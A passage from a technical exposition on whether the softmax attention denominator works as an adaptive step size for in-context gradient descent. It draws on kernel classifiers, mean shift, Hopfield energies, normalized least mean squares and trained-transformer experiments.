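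Only the confidence changes. The model turns the class scores into probabilities with another softmax, so multiplying all the scores by a number above 1 makes the probabilities more extreme. Dragutinović and colleagues therefore describe the adaptive rate as a correction to confidence. They argue that a test input with many near neighbours probably lies where several classes meet, so the prediction there should be more cautious.

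Suppose the kernel is 1 for near neighbours and negligible for everything else. One test input has 20 neighbours of class A and 10 of class B, and another has 3 neighbours, all of class A. A fixed step with $\eta/N = 1$ gives gaps between the class scores of 10 and 3, so the prediction is more confident for the input with mixed neighbours. Softmax with $c_\eta = 1$ gives gaps of 0.33 and 1, so the prediction is more confident for the input whose neighbours are all of class A, which is more sensible.

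But the denominator contains no labels, so thirty neighbours of class A give the same $Z$ as the mixed thirty. The caution about mixed neighbourhoods comes from the division and the labels together, because the output is the share of the attention weight that falls on each class. A share also discards the amount of evidence. Thirty neighbours of class A and a single one both give A a share of 1, although thirty are better evidence than one. The test token's own term in the denominator restores some of this difference, since the shares become $30/31$ and $1/2$.

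The scale $c_\eta$ caps the model's confidence. If all the weight falls on one of $C$ classes, it gives that class the probability $e^{c_\eta}/(e^{c_\eta} + C - 1)$. For five classes and $c_\eta = 5$ this is 97%, however many demonstrations agree.

The argument about the top class assumes that the scores consist only of the attention output. Real transformer layers add that output to a vector that may already favour some class. Suppose this starting vector favours B by 0.5 for the input $(1, 0)$ and A by 0.3 for the input $(-1, 0)$. Softmax attention without the test token pushes toward A by 0.46 in the first case and toward B by 0.46 in the second, so the model answers B both times. A fixed step gives the same answers only if $\eta/N$ is below 0.79 for $(1, 0)$ and above 1.29 for $(-1, 0)$, so no fixed step size can give both answers.

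In regression the size of the output is the answer, so changing the step size changes the answer. Suppose ten demonstrations with label 1 lie next to one test input and a single demonstration with label 1 lies next to another. If the kernel is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, a fixed step predicts $10\,\eta/N$ for the first input and $\eta/N$ for the second. The correct answer is 1 for both, and dividing the kernel-weighted sum of labels by $Z$ gives it.

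### A step on a local average

The regression example suggests another derivation, in which the demonstrations near the query vote on a single output $c$. Write $\kappa_i = \kappa(q, k_i)$ and take the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_q(c) = \frac12 \sum_{i} \kappa_i\, \lVert c - v_i \rVert^2 .$$

Each demonstration pulls $c$ toward its own value, with a strength equal to its similarity to the query. The gradient is

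$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_q(c) = \sum_i \kappa_i\,(c - v_i) = Z(q)\, c - \sum_i \kappa_i v_i .$$

Differentiating again gives the curvature, which is $Z(q)$ in every direction. A gradient step of size $1/Z(q)$ from any starting point $c_0$ gives

$$c_0 - \frac{1}{Z(q)}\Big(Z(q)\,c_0 - \sum_i \kappa_i v_i\Big) = \frac{\sum_i \kappa_i v_i}{Z(q)} = A(q).$$

The starting point cancels, leaving the softmax output, which is also the Nadaraya–Watson estimate. This update is Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature and so reaches the minimum of a quadratic in one step.

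In the running example, with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values $+1$ and $-1$, the query $(1, 0)$ has $Z = 3.72$. From $c_0 = 0$ the gradient is $-1.72$, and a step size of $1/3.72$ gives 0.46. From $c_0 = 10$ the gradient is 35.5, and the same step size again gives 0.46. A fixed step size of 0.3 gives 0.52 from 0 and $-0.64$ from 10. Repeating steps of this size would still converge for this query, but would diverge for $(2, 0)$, where $Z = 8.39$ and every step multiplies the error by $1 - 0.3 \times 8.39 = -1.5$. Any step size above $2/Z(q)$ diverges, so a good step size has to shrink as $Z(q)$ grows.

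This derivation also accounts for the zero-shot term, which the inner-product loss could not. Let the step start from the zero-shot output $A_R(q)$, and let the loss contain only the demonstrations. Its gradient there is $Z_D\,(A_R - A_D)$. A step of size $1/(Z_D + Z_R)$ gives

$$A_R + \frac{Z_D}{Z_D + Z_R}\,(A_D - A_R),$$

which is exactly softmax attention over the whole prompt. In the earlier example with a zero-shot output of 4, the demonstrations pull the output toward their own 0.46, and the step covers 79% of the distance.

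One can also add the demonstrations one at a time. Each moves the running output a fraction $\kappa_i/Z_i$ of the way toward its value, where $Z_i$ is the sum of the first $i$ kernel values. In the running example, the first demonstration sets the output to 1, and the second moves it by $\frac{1}{3.72}(-1 - 1) = -0.54$ to 0.46. The final output doesn't depend on the order.

The match is exact, but the step no longer trains a layer, because the variable $c$ is the answer to one query, and every new query has its own loss and its own $c$. The derivation also uses little that is specific to attention. Every weighted average with positive weights minimizes a weighted sum of squares, so even the plain average of ten numbers is one gradient step with step size $1/10$. Unlike the losses that can be constructed for an arbitrary query-dependent update, this loss does have a natural meaning, because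 it measures how well the output fits the values of similar demonstrations. Still, saying that attention takes a Newton step on a local loss adds little to saying that it computes a local average.

### A step on the query

The denominator is itself a function of the query, and its logarithm has a useful gradient. With $\beta = 1/\tau$ for the scaling of the scores,

$$\nabla_q\, \frac{1}{\beta}\log \sum_i e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i} = \frac{\sum_i e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}\, k_i}{\sum_i e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i}} .$$

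The right-hand side is softmax attention with the keys as values. *Attention in a family of Boltzmann machines emerging from modern Hopfield networks* (2022) uses this relation to obtain softmax as the derivative of a log-sum-exponential. The division by $Z$ comes from the logarithm, because the gradient of $\log Z$ is the gradient of $Z$ divided by $Z$.

Statisticians had a step of this kind before transformers. The mean shift of a point is the weighted average of the data points around it, minus the point itself. *Mean Shift, Mode Seeking, and Clustering* defines it this way, with a kernel for the weights, and traces the name to Fukunaga and Hostetler. To see why it follows a gradient, take the Gaussian kernel of width $h$ and add up its values over all keys, which estimates how densely the keys lie around $q$:

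$$f(q) = \sum_i e^{-\lVert q - k_i\rVert^2/2h^2}, \qquad \nabla f(q) = \frac{f(q)}{h^2}\,\big(m(q) - q\big),$$

where $m(q)$ is the weighted average of the keys. Rearranging gives

$$m(q) - q = \frac{h^2}{f(q)}\,\nabla f(q).$$

Moving $q$ to $m(q)$ is therefore one step uphill on the density, with step size $h^2/f(q)$. The step is long where keys are sparse and short near a peak. "Adaptive step size" is the correct name here, because the step moves $q$ and the step size depends on $q$'s current position, as in many optimization methods.

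Comaniciu and Meer (2002), in *Mean Shift*, prove that repeated mean shifts converge to a stationary point of the density and connect the procedure to the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Their *Mean Shift Analysis and Applications* explains that convergence needs a proof because the mean shift points along the gradient, and moving along the gradient is sure to increase the density only when the steps are infinitely small. For a kernel that falls off quadratically to zero, the paper shows that each move raises the density estimate by at least an amount proportional to the squared length of the move. The paper also uses the method to smooth images without blurring edges, by shifting each pixel toward pixels with similar position and brightness. On a 256-by-256 photograph, the shifts converged after about three moves on average.

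If all keys have the same length and $h^2 = \tau$, the Gaussian weights equal the softmax weights for every query, so $m(q)$ is softmax attention with the keys as values.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, reached the same step from research on associative memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns and completes a damaged one by changing it until an energy function reaches a minimum. For stored patterns $k_i$ and a current state $q$, they define the energy

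$$E(q) = \frac12 \lVert q \rVert^2 - \frac1\beta \log \sum_i e^{\beta\, q\cdot k_i} + \text{const}.$$

With the keys as values, the energy's gradient is $q - A(q)$. A step of size $\gamma$ gives $q - \gamma\,(q - A(q))$, and as *Entropy Rectifying Guidance for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2025) points out, $\gamma = 1$ gives the softmax attention update. With the usual scaling, $\beta = 1/\sqrt d$, the attention weights are those of a standard transformer head.

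The step size here is 1 for every query. The denominator belongs to the energy, and the division appears when one differentiates the logarithm. For keys of equal length $M$, Ramsauer and colleagues' constant makes the energy equal to

$$E(q) = -\frac1\beta \log\Big(\frac1N \sum_i e^{-\beta \lVert q - k_i \rVert^2/2}\Big),$$

minus the logarithm of the density from the mean-shift derivation, up to constants. So the same move is a step of size $h^2/f(q)$ on the density and a step of size 1 on its rescaled logarithm. Whether the denominator is a step size depends on which function one chooses to climb.

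Ramsauer and colleagues use the concave-convex procedure to prove that the energy never rises. The energy is the convex function $\frac12\lVert q\rVert^2$ minus a convex logarithm. Replacing the logarithm with its tangent at the current query gives a quadratic that lies above the energy and touches it at that query. The minimum of this quadratic is $A(q)$, so moving there can't raise the energy, and no one has to tune the step size.

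Where repeated steps end depends on $\beta$. In the running example with $\beta = 1$, the query $(2, 0)$ moves to $(0.88, 0.12)$, then to $(0.68, 0.32)$, and eventually to the average of both keys, $(0.5, 0.5)$. With $\beta = 4$ it settles at $(0.98, 0.02)$, close to the first key. Ramsauer and colleagues call the second outcome retrieval of a pattern, and they prove that when the patterns are well separated, a single update gets close to the end point, which suits transformers because a layer acts only once.

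The keys and values are equal here, whereas in-context learning uses keys for the inputs and values for the labels. Ramsauer and colleagues allow the values to be a fixed linear function of the keys, but such a function can't recover a label that the key has erased. In-context learning still fits if we store each demonstration as a whole pattern $(x_i, y_i)$ and treat the test token $(x, 0)$ as a pattern with its label missing. The zeros in the test token remove the labels from the scores, so the first step fills the label slot with the softmax average of the labels. In the running example this average is 0.46, as before.

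A second step no longer matches regression, because the guessed label now enters the scores and demonstrations that agree with it gain weight. The guess moves from 0.46 to 0.60 and settles at 0.86 after many steps. Without an output scale, it cannot leave the range of the stored labels. Enough gradient steps on a kernel regression, however, would fit the label 1 exactly.

A transformer layer also adds the attention output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. If the keys serve as values and the output matrices are suitable, the new vector is $q + A(q)$. This is a gradient ascent step on $\log Z$, without the term $\frac12\lVert q\rVert^2$ that keeps the Hopfield state bounded. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) cites the Energy Transformer, a redesigned architecture whose whole block performs gradient descent on one such energy, but its designers had to build that property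 in.

### Step size or output scale?

The kernel classifier is the only one of the three derivations that concerns weights that learn from the demonstrations, and the only one where calling the denominator an adaptive step size affects what one believes about in-context learning. In ordinary training, the step size may vary between steps and depend on the data, but training ends before the test input arrives. The rate $\eta(X)$ depends on the test input, like the supposed constant $D$ in Ren and Liu's theorem, so two test inputs after the same prompt need two different training runs.

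Dragutinović and colleagues state that the rate depends on the position of the test input relative to the demonstrations. The term "context-adaptive" still suggests a weaker dependence, in which the rate adjusts to the demonstrations but is the same for every test input.

The classifier's output after a gradient step from zero weights is proportional to the step size. Taking a fixed step and dividing the output by $Z(x)$ therefore gives the same result as including $1/Z(x)$ in the step size, but only the fixed step gives one set of weights that works for every test input. The two are no longer equivalent if the initial weights are nonzero, because the step size scales only the update, while dividing the output also scales the contribution of the initial weights.

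In the example with a zero-shot token, the test input's own token contributes 4 to the unnormalized sum and the demonstrations contribute 1.72, with $Z = 4.72$. If the denominator acted as a step size, it would scale only the update to a layer that outputs 4, and the result would be $4 + 1.72/4.72 = 4.36$. Softmax attention gives 1.21 because it divides the 4 as well, so within a single head the denominator scales the whole output.

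The denominator $Z$ can still be read as an adaptive step size if the starting prediction reaches the output without being divided by $Z$, as it can through the residual connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. If the input vector carries the prediction 4 and the head attends only to the two demonstrations, the layer gives $4 + 0.46 = 4.46$, and $Z$ scales only the update. For the update to be a gradient step on squared error, the values must also hold the errors left by the starting prediction, as they do in the construction of von Oswald and colleagues.

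### Denominators that depend on the training input

Some learning rules divide the step by a quantity from the data without involving the test input. The plain delta rule, which *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* derives as an online gradient step on a squared error, is

$$W \leftarrow W + \lambda\,(y - Wx)\,x^{\top}.$$

It is also known as least mean squares. Its normalized version, normalized least mean squares, divides by the squared length of the training input:

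$$W \leftarrow W + \mu\,\frac{(y - Wx)\,x^{\top}}{\epsilon + \lVert x \rVert^2}.$$

With $\mu = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$, the layer fits the example exactly after one step. In the first worked gradient step, the input $(1, 2)$ had $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 5$, so the rule gives a step size of 0.2, the value that hit the target. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents very short inputs from causing huge steps, much as the test token's own term limits $\eta(X)$.

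Both normalized least mean squares and softmax attention prevent overshooting by dividing by a sum of similarities. In normalized least mean squares that sum has a single term, the similarity of the training input to itself, so the division happens once, when the example arrives, and the same matrix is then applied to every query. Suppose the only example has input $(1, 0)$ and label 1. Normalized least mean squares gives the weights $(1, 0)$, which output 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 2 for $(2, 0)$. Softmax attention over the same example outputs 1 for every query, because the denominator $Z(q)$ equals the one kernel value and cancels it. Normalized gradient descent, which divides by the length of the gradient, also fixes its step before any test input appears.

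The contrast appears again when one derives a gradient step for a softmax layer itself. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* does this for its growing softmax memory. One can't take an arbitrarily small step by appending an ordinary entry, because any new key changes the denominator by a finite amount, however small its value vector. That is why every entry in this memory has its own weight $w_i$:

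$$s(q) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, e^{k_i\cdot q}\, v_i}{\sum_i w_i\, e^{k_i\cdot q}} .$$

An entry with a tiny weight now has a tiny effect. For a training input $q_t$, differentiating by the weight of an entry with key $k$ and value $v$ gives

$$\frac{\partial s(q_t)}{\partial w} = \frac{e^{k\cdot q_t}}{D(q_t)}\,\big(v - s(q_t)\big),$$

where $D(q_t)$ is the denominator at the training input. Raising the weight pulls the output toward $v$, and the pull is weaker where the memory is already dense. So the exact gradient of a softmax layer does contain a density-dependent factor, but it uses the density around the training input. The memory then divides by a second denominator, at the test input, whenever it answers a query. That second division is part of the model that learns, and the first is part of the learning.

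### Several layers

A stack of attention layers shows most clearly what the denominator does as a step size, because later layers can correct the errors of earlier ones. Take the construction of Cheng and colleagues, where each layer adds a kernel-weighted sum of the remaining errors, and let each point use the step size $1/Z(x)$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the demonstrations, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with the entries $Z(x_1), \dots, Z(x_N)$. Each layer multiplies the vector of errors on the demonstrations by

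$$I - D^{-1}K .$$

The rows of $D^{-1}K$ are softmax weights, so they are positive and sum to 1, and no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value. The matrix has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix $D^{-1/2}KD^{-1/2}$, and these are positive when the inputs are distinct. The eigenvalues therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the errors shrink to zero for every prompt with distinct inputs.

A fixed step size has no such guarantee. In the running example, a step size of 0.5 reduced the errors from 1 to 0.14 in one layer. If the inputs are twice as long, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, the kernel value of an input with itself rises from $e$ to $e^4 = 54.6$. The fixed step then multiplies the errors by $-25.8$, while the softmax step multiplies them by 0.036. Linear attention had the same problem with inputs larger than those in training. The denominator solves it by adjusting the step size to the prompt.

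But an ordinary step size changes only how fast training converges. Gradient descent on kernel regression from zero reaches the same function for every step size that is small enough, and the denominator changes that function. For the original example the fixed-step layers converge to

$$f(q) = \frac{e^{q_1} - e^{q_2}}{e - 1},$$

and the softmax layers converge to

$$f(q) = \frac{e+1}{e-1}\cdot\frac{e^{q_1} - e^{q_2}}{e^{q_1} + e^{q_2}} .$$

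Both functions equal 1 and $-1$ at the demonstrations. For the query $(2, 0)$, the first gives 3.72 and the second gives 1.65. The difference persists after infinitely many layers because the step size of the softmax update varies with the evaluation point.

One can remove the query from the step size altogether by moving the denominator into the features. Let the layer receive $\psi(q) = \phi(q)/Z(q)$ instead of $\phi(q)$. The previous section's argument ruled out any feature map that stays the same for all prompts, but $\psi$ depends on the keys in the prompt. On these features, softmax attention over the demonstrations is exactly one gradient step from zero weights on the inner-product loss

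$$-\sum_i Z(k_i)\; v_i\cdot W\psi(k_i),$$

with step size 1. The factor $Z(k_i)$ cancels the division inside $\psi(k_i)$, so the update is the familiar $\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^{\top}$, and one matrix serves every query. Each demonstration now has an effective step size of its own, as in normalized least mean squares, but it is larger in dense regions instead of smaller. The values affect only the weights, and the keys affect both the weights and the features. A demonstration with value 0 therefore leaves the matrix unchanged and still lowers the output for the query $(1, 0)$ from 0.46 to 0.27, because its key raises $Z(q)$ from 3.72 to 6.44 and so shrinks that query's features.

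## Do trained softmax layers use the denominator as a step size?

Dragutinović and colleagues trained single softmax layers on a classification task, and most of the layers learned to compute the kernel gradient step with step size $\eta(X)$. Compared with a fixed step size, this adaptive one made the model's confidence more appropriate but hardly changed its accuracy. Zhang and Cao's *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* describes a different construction, in which the denominator depends on the weights being trained, not on the test input, and the layer outputs a weight vector instead of a label.

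### A classifier on the sphere

For each prompt, Dragutinović and colleagues draw $C$ class vectors at random from the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and each point on the sphere belongs to the class whose vector is nearest. The model sees $N$ demonstrations and a test input, all of length 1, but not the class vectors. Each class supplies the same number of demonstrations, so the model can't succeed by giving the most common label. The main run has 5 classes, 100 demonstrations and 5 dimensions.

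The model is a single attention layer with one head and no layer normalization, feed-forward network or positional encoding. It was trained on batches of 2,048 new prompts, for 200,000 batches with linear attention and 2 million with softmax.

For comparison they fitted the gradient step directly. For the softmax version they tried 100 values each of the kernel width $\sigma$ and the output scale $c_\eta$, and kept the pair with the lowest cross-entropy loss on 10,000 prompts. They then compared the trained layer with the fitted step on three measures, which they took from von Oswald and colleagues:

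- the size of the difference between the two predictions;
- the cosine similarity between the two models' sensitivities, that is, the derivatives of their predictions with respect to the test input;
- the size of the difference between those sensitivities.

In the main run, the trained layer and the fitted step had almost equal loss, prediction entropy and correct-class probability on 512 individual prompts. Trained linear attention matched an ordinary gradient step in the same way.

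With three dimensions, the trained weight matrices gave an output scale of 7.15 and a query-key scale corresponding to a kernel width of about 0.30. At that width, a demonstration at a right angle to the test input gets about 1/59,000 of the weight of one identical to it. The kernel step with these two values reproduced the layer, and changing them by 20 to 30% produced a clear mismatch.

The match was less certain in other dimensions. With $d = 2$, the attention weights were so concentrated that the sensitivities became numerically unstable. With $d = 10$, the layer differed slightly from the fitted step, probably because $c_\eta$ was still growing when training ended. The best value of $c_\eta$ in the search was near 8,000.

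A softmax layer divides by $Z$ whatever its weights are, so the experiments don't test whether the layer has a denominator. Training determines what goes into the scores and values. A trained layer could have mixed the labels into its scores, or spread its attention so widely that $Z$ was nearly constant. The match shows that the learned scores compare inputs and that the values carry labels, as the kernel step requires.

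### Kernel width or step size?

Unlike linear attention, softmax attention can learn the kernel width here, and its scale varies with the test input. Dragutinović and colleagues separated these two differences by comparing four models at different prompt lengths.

| Model | Kernel width | Step size | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear attention | None (raw scores) | Fixed | Worse than softmax |
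| Softmax, $\sigma = 1$ | Fixed, not tuned | Adaptive | Little gain |
| Kernel gradient step | Fitted | Fixed | Accuracy close to softmax, higher loss |
| Softmax | Learned | Adaptive | Best |

The kernel step's accuracy is as expected, since dividing all the class scores by $Z(x)$ doesn't change which is largest. Any small difference in accuracy can come only from how the widths were set, by a search in one model and by training in the other.

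The same argument explains why the softmax layer with $\sigma = 1$ fails. It has the same accuracy as a fixed-step classifier with this width, which is far too large for the unit sphere. The kernel values lie between $e^{-2} = 0.14$ and 1, so the nearest possible demonstration counts only 7.4 times as much as the farthest. Many moderately close demonstrations of one class can therefore outweigh a few very close ones of another. Linear attention has the same problem, and in a two-dimensional example it did badly on classes that occupied small, crowded parts of the circle.

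In this comparison, the difference in loss is the result that concerns the denominator. Cross-entropy loss is high for confident mistakes. It is 0.01 when the correct class gets a probability of 99% and 4.6 when it gets 1%. A fixed step size large enough to make the easy answers confident also makes some wrong answers confident, so the search selected a smaller step size as a compromise. Softmax, by contrast, can give confident predictions on some test inputs and less confident ones on others.

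So a scale that varies with the test input is useful in this task. But the comparison doesn't distinguish a step size from an output scale, because the two are equivalent when the classifier starts from zero weights, as it does in all four models.

### Dense and sparse regions

To find where the fixed step performs worse, Dragutinović and colleagues generated 10,000 two-dimensional prompts and kept the 3,996 whose demonstrations were most clearly concentrated on one side of the circle. They tested each prompt with two inputs, one placed where the most demonstrations lay within about 73 degrees of it and the other where the fewest did.

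The best fixed step size differed between the two sets of test inputs, so no single value was best for both. The adaptive step size, which is larger in sparse regions, adjusted to this difference. The loss was also lower in sparse regions, which supports the explanation that inputs in crowded regions are harder.

That explanation depends on how they generate the data. Every class has 20 demonstrations in the prompt, however much of the sphere it covers. The demonstrations are therefore crowded where several class vectors lie close together, which is also where the boundaries are. If each class instead formed a tight cluster with empty space between clusters, the densest regions would be the easiest to classify, and that explanation would not justify a smaller step there.

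The advantage also depends on the dimension. With 100 demonstrations and the best kernel width, the kernel sum in $\eta(X)$ varied most between prompts, relative to its mean, for $d = 2$ and $d = 3$. In higher dimensions most demonstrations are nearly orthogonal to the test input, so the best kernel is wider and a constant step size approximates $\eta(X)$ better.

The test token's own term in the denominator weakens the adaptation further. At the width learned for $d = 3$, the kernel values of 100 demonstrations spread evenly over the sphere would sum to about 4.6 at any test input. The test token adds 1 to this sum, which reduces the class scores by 18%. Where the demonstrations' kernel values sum to only 1, the test token's term halves the scores.

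### Selection and elimination

Training did not produce the kernel step in every run. In most runs, the layer attended to the demonstrations nearest the test input and copied their labels, a strategy that Dragutinović and colleagues call selection. In some runs, it attended to the farthest demonstrations and subtracted their labels, which they call elimination. They ran 20 random seeds in each of several settings and found elimination more often when there were few classes.

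Elimination corresponds to a negative scale on the scores and a negative output scale. Its weights are proportional to

$$e^{-x \cdot x_i/\sigma^2} = e^{x \cdot (-x_i)/\sigma^2},$$

so the layer behaves as if each demonstration sat at the opposite point of the sphere, $-x_i$, with its label counted against the class. In this task that is valid evidence. If $z_j$ is the class vector nearest to $x_i$, then $x_i \cdot z_j$ is the largest of the dot products, so $-x_i \cdot z_j$ is the smallest, and $z_j$ is the class vector farthest from $-x_i$. The opposite point therefore never belongs to the class of $x_i$, except in ties. With two classes, ruling out one settles the answer. With five, it leaves four, which may be why elimination is rarer there.

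Elimination can still be written as a gradient step on the inner-product loss, with inputs $-x_i$ and targets $-y_i$. But these are invented training examples that happen to be correct on a sphere with nearest-vector labels. The denominator now measures how crowded the opposite side of the sphere is, so $\eta(X)$ can't be explained as taking smaller steps in crowded neighbourhoods.

### A denominator that belongs to the step

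In the kernel classifier, the query is the test input, so the denominator is too. Zhang and Cao put the current weights of a linear classifier in the query's place. Labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and each demonstration enters the prompt as the single vector $z_i = y_i x_i$. The last token holds a weight vector $\theta$ instead of a test input. The classifier is right about demonstration $i$ when $\theta \cdot z_i$ is positive, and its loss is the average of an exponential:

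$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}, \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\, z_i .$$

Let the query be $-\theta$ and the keys be $z_i$. The exponentiated score of demonstration $i$ is then exactly its loss, and the denominator is $N\mathcal{L}(\theta)$. With $\eta z_i$ as the values, the layer adds to $\theta$ the quantity

$$\eta\,\frac{\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}\, z_i}{\sum_i e^{-\theta\cdot z_i}} = -\eta\,\frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\mathcal{L}(\theta)} .$$

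This is exactly one step of normalized gradient descent for every prompt. Each further layer takes another step, and one head per layer is enough.

In the running example, the demonstrations $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ with labels $+1$ and $-1$ become $z_1 = (1, 0)$ and $z_2 = (0, -1)$. From $\theta = (0,0)$ with $\eta = 1$, both receive weight one half, and the first layer moves $\theta$ to $(0.5, -0.5)$. The loss falls from 1 to 0.61. The second layer makes the same move, to $(1, -1)$, and the loss falls to 0.37. A plain gradient step would have moved each coordinate by only 0.30 the second time, because the gradient shrinks with the loss.

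The normalizer here depends on the demonstrations and the current weights, both of which exist before any test input arrives. The same final weights $(1, -1)$ are used for every test input, giving an output of 1 for $(1, 0)$ and 2 for $(2, 0)$. So the denominator is part of the step, and the objection to $\eta(X)$, that every test input needs its own training run, doesn't apply.

The denominator can also disappear from the step size. Since $\nabla \mathcal{L}/\mathcal{L}$ is the gradient of $\log \mathcal{L}$, the layer takes a step of size $\eta$ on the log of the loss. The same relation gives the Hopfield update from $\log Z$, with the state in place of the classifier's weights.

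In this construction, the exponential is the slope of the loss, whereas in the kernel classifier it is a similarity between inputs. The match works because the exponential function is its own derivative. For the usual logistic loss, demonstration $i$ would need a weight proportional to $1/(1 + e^{\theta\cdot z_i})$, which this head doesn't produce. Zhang and Cao acknowledge that they use "logistic regression" loosely for the exponential loss.

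The layer also never receives the test input $x$. It outputs $\theta$, and something else must compute $\theta \cdot x$ to classify $x$. This avoids the difficulty about test inputs partly by changing the task to one the authors call in-context weight prediction.

Normalization helps because the loss and gradient shrink toward zero once a classifier separates the demonstrations, which slows plain gradient descent. With normalization, the direction of $\theta$ approaches the maximum-margin classifier, which keeps the nearest demonstration as far from the boundary as possible. The error after $L$ layers is at most of order $\log N/(\eta L)$. The corresponding rate for plain gradient descent is $\log\log L/\log L$, so a network would need exponentially many layers to reach the same accuracy.

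### Does training find the normalized step?

Zhang and Cao trained one softmax layer to imitate a plain gradient step of size $\alpha$. The demonstrations were Gaussian, and the gradient step started from random weight vectors of length 1. They prove that training the layer from zero weights keeps its matrices in the form of the construction, with only two numbers left to learn. When the number of demonstrations is at least of order $d^2$, these numbers converge to near the construction's values, with a step size of about $1.65\,\alpha$ for inputs of variance 1. Simulations with 60 to 150 demonstrations in 20 to 30 dimensions were consistent with this result.

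They conclude that the transformer learns normalized gradient descent even though its teacher uses the plain kind, and suggest that transformers may be more than imitators of algorithms. The factor 1.65 suggests a less striking explanation. It is about $e^{1/2}$, the typical value of the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ at the random starting weights. The layer has to divide by the loss, and training compensates as well as a constant can, by multiplying the step by the average loss. On this explanation, the layer imitates plain gradient descent as closely as it can, and the normalization remains because the architecture imposes it. In the smallest simulated setting, the loss varies between prompts by only about a quarter of its mean, so a constant works well.

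The difference between normalized and plain gradient descent appears when the trained layer runs repeatedly, because the loss then falls well below its starting value. On new prompts with 500 demonstrations from reshaped Gaussian, Laplace and uniform distributions, the repeated layer stayed very close to normalized gradient descent and found the true classifier faster than plain gradient descent did. The theorem already implies this close match, given the trained weights.

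In a final experiment, Zhang and Cao trained networks that apply the same layer 5, 10 or 20 times, using the true classifier as the target instead of a gradient-descent teacher. Deeper networks reached lower errors, and the weights of the 20-layer network had the pattern of the construction. This is better evidence that training favours the normalized step, though their convergence proof doesn't cover this setting.

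*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) proves that multi-head softmax attention can approximate ordinary in-context gradient descent on convex losses. With enough heads, a network can therefore avoid the normalization, though with some approximation error.

### Results on other tasks

Outside classification, *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a softmax transformer that estimates how much reward to expect from each state of a process, given a record of past states and rewards. Each layer corrects the estimate for a state using a softmax-weighted average of the errors in the record. The paper proves that the transformer's weights are a global minimizer of a pretraining loss. In a test on 300 random tasks with a 15-layer network, the error fell as the record grew.

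As in the kernel classifier, the denominator depends on the state whose value the layer is estimating. But the convergence proof requires the record to contain every state and each state to put most of its attention on earlier visits to itself. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, that share must exceed 95%. Almost all the weight in the average is then on visits to one state, so dividing by $Z$ amounts to dividing by the number of visits. In this special case the denominator is close to an ordinary step size, because every test input is also a training input.

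Other results contradict the general claim in the title *Softmax > Linear*. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) reports that linear attention consistently beat softmax on in-context linear regression, though the margin narrowed as prompts grew longer. In this task, the correct output keeps growing with the input, which suits raw attention scores.

Getting the confidence right doesn't always require an adaptive scale either. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studied linear attention on prompts with random labels, where the log-odds of the two classes are a linear function of the input. The theory predicts that, with long prompts and many training prompts, the layer outputs the true log-odds, so one fixed scale gives the right confidence for every test input. The paper also reports qualitatively related behaviour in softmax attention.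 The adaptive step helps Dragutinović and colleagues' model because the classes in their task have sharp boundaries in varied arrangements, so no single scale fits them all.

In some heads of trained models, the denominator hardly adapts. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) replaces it with a constant in heads that spread their attention over many positions and depend little on content. Because the denominator in these heads sums over so many terms, it stays near its expected value for a given current token and type of text.

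A denominator can also matter for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. In the ablations in *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025), normalization was central to preserving performance, more so than positive weights alone. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) proposes that the denominator mainly keeps the numerator stable in long contexts, and that its exact form is secondary. If a layer benefits from dividing by $Z$, that is therefore weak evidence that $Z$ sets an adaptive step size.

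### Conditions of the experiments

The unit-length inputs matter for interpreting Dragutinović and colleagues' results, because $Z$ measures density only when all keys have the same length. Zhang and Cao don't need this condition, but they assume that some linear classifier classifies every demonstration correctly, and their proofs concern attention-only networks.

Both sets of experiments also give the model a new task in almost every prompt, so it can't memorize the answers. Dragutinović and colleagues made memorization possible by adding a feed-forward network and labelling all training prompts with a limited number of class-vector sets. With 2 sets, the model memorized them almost at once. With 4, 8 or 16, it first learned to use the demonstrations and then gradually lost the ability. In a run with 16 sets, the weights resembled the kernel step when in-context accuracy peaked, but not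 by the end of training. With 512 or 2,048 sets, in-context learning lasted longer.

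## When does softmax attention reduce to a linear gradient step by itself?

Softmax attention approaches a gradient step on a plain linear layer when all its scores are close to zero, or when the prompt is long and the keys come from a Gaussian distribution. In both cases the layer keeps its exponential and denominator, and the denominator helps produce the match.

### Scores close to zero

Near zero the exponential is almost a straight line, $e^s \approx 1 + s$. Let the query absorb $\tau$, so that $s_i = q \cdot k_i$, and let a bar denote an average over the $N$ demonstrations. The denominator is then about $N(1 + \bar s)$, and the weight of demonstration $i$ is

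$$\frac{1 + s_i}{N(1 + \bar s)} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,(1 + s_i - \bar s),$$

if we ignore products of scores. Adding up the values with these weights gives

$$A(q) \approx \bar v + \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \big((k_i - \bar k)\cdot q\big)\, v_i .$$

The output is the mean value plus $1/N$ times linear attention with centred keys. Centring the values in the linear attention term as well would not change the output, because the centred scores sum to zero.

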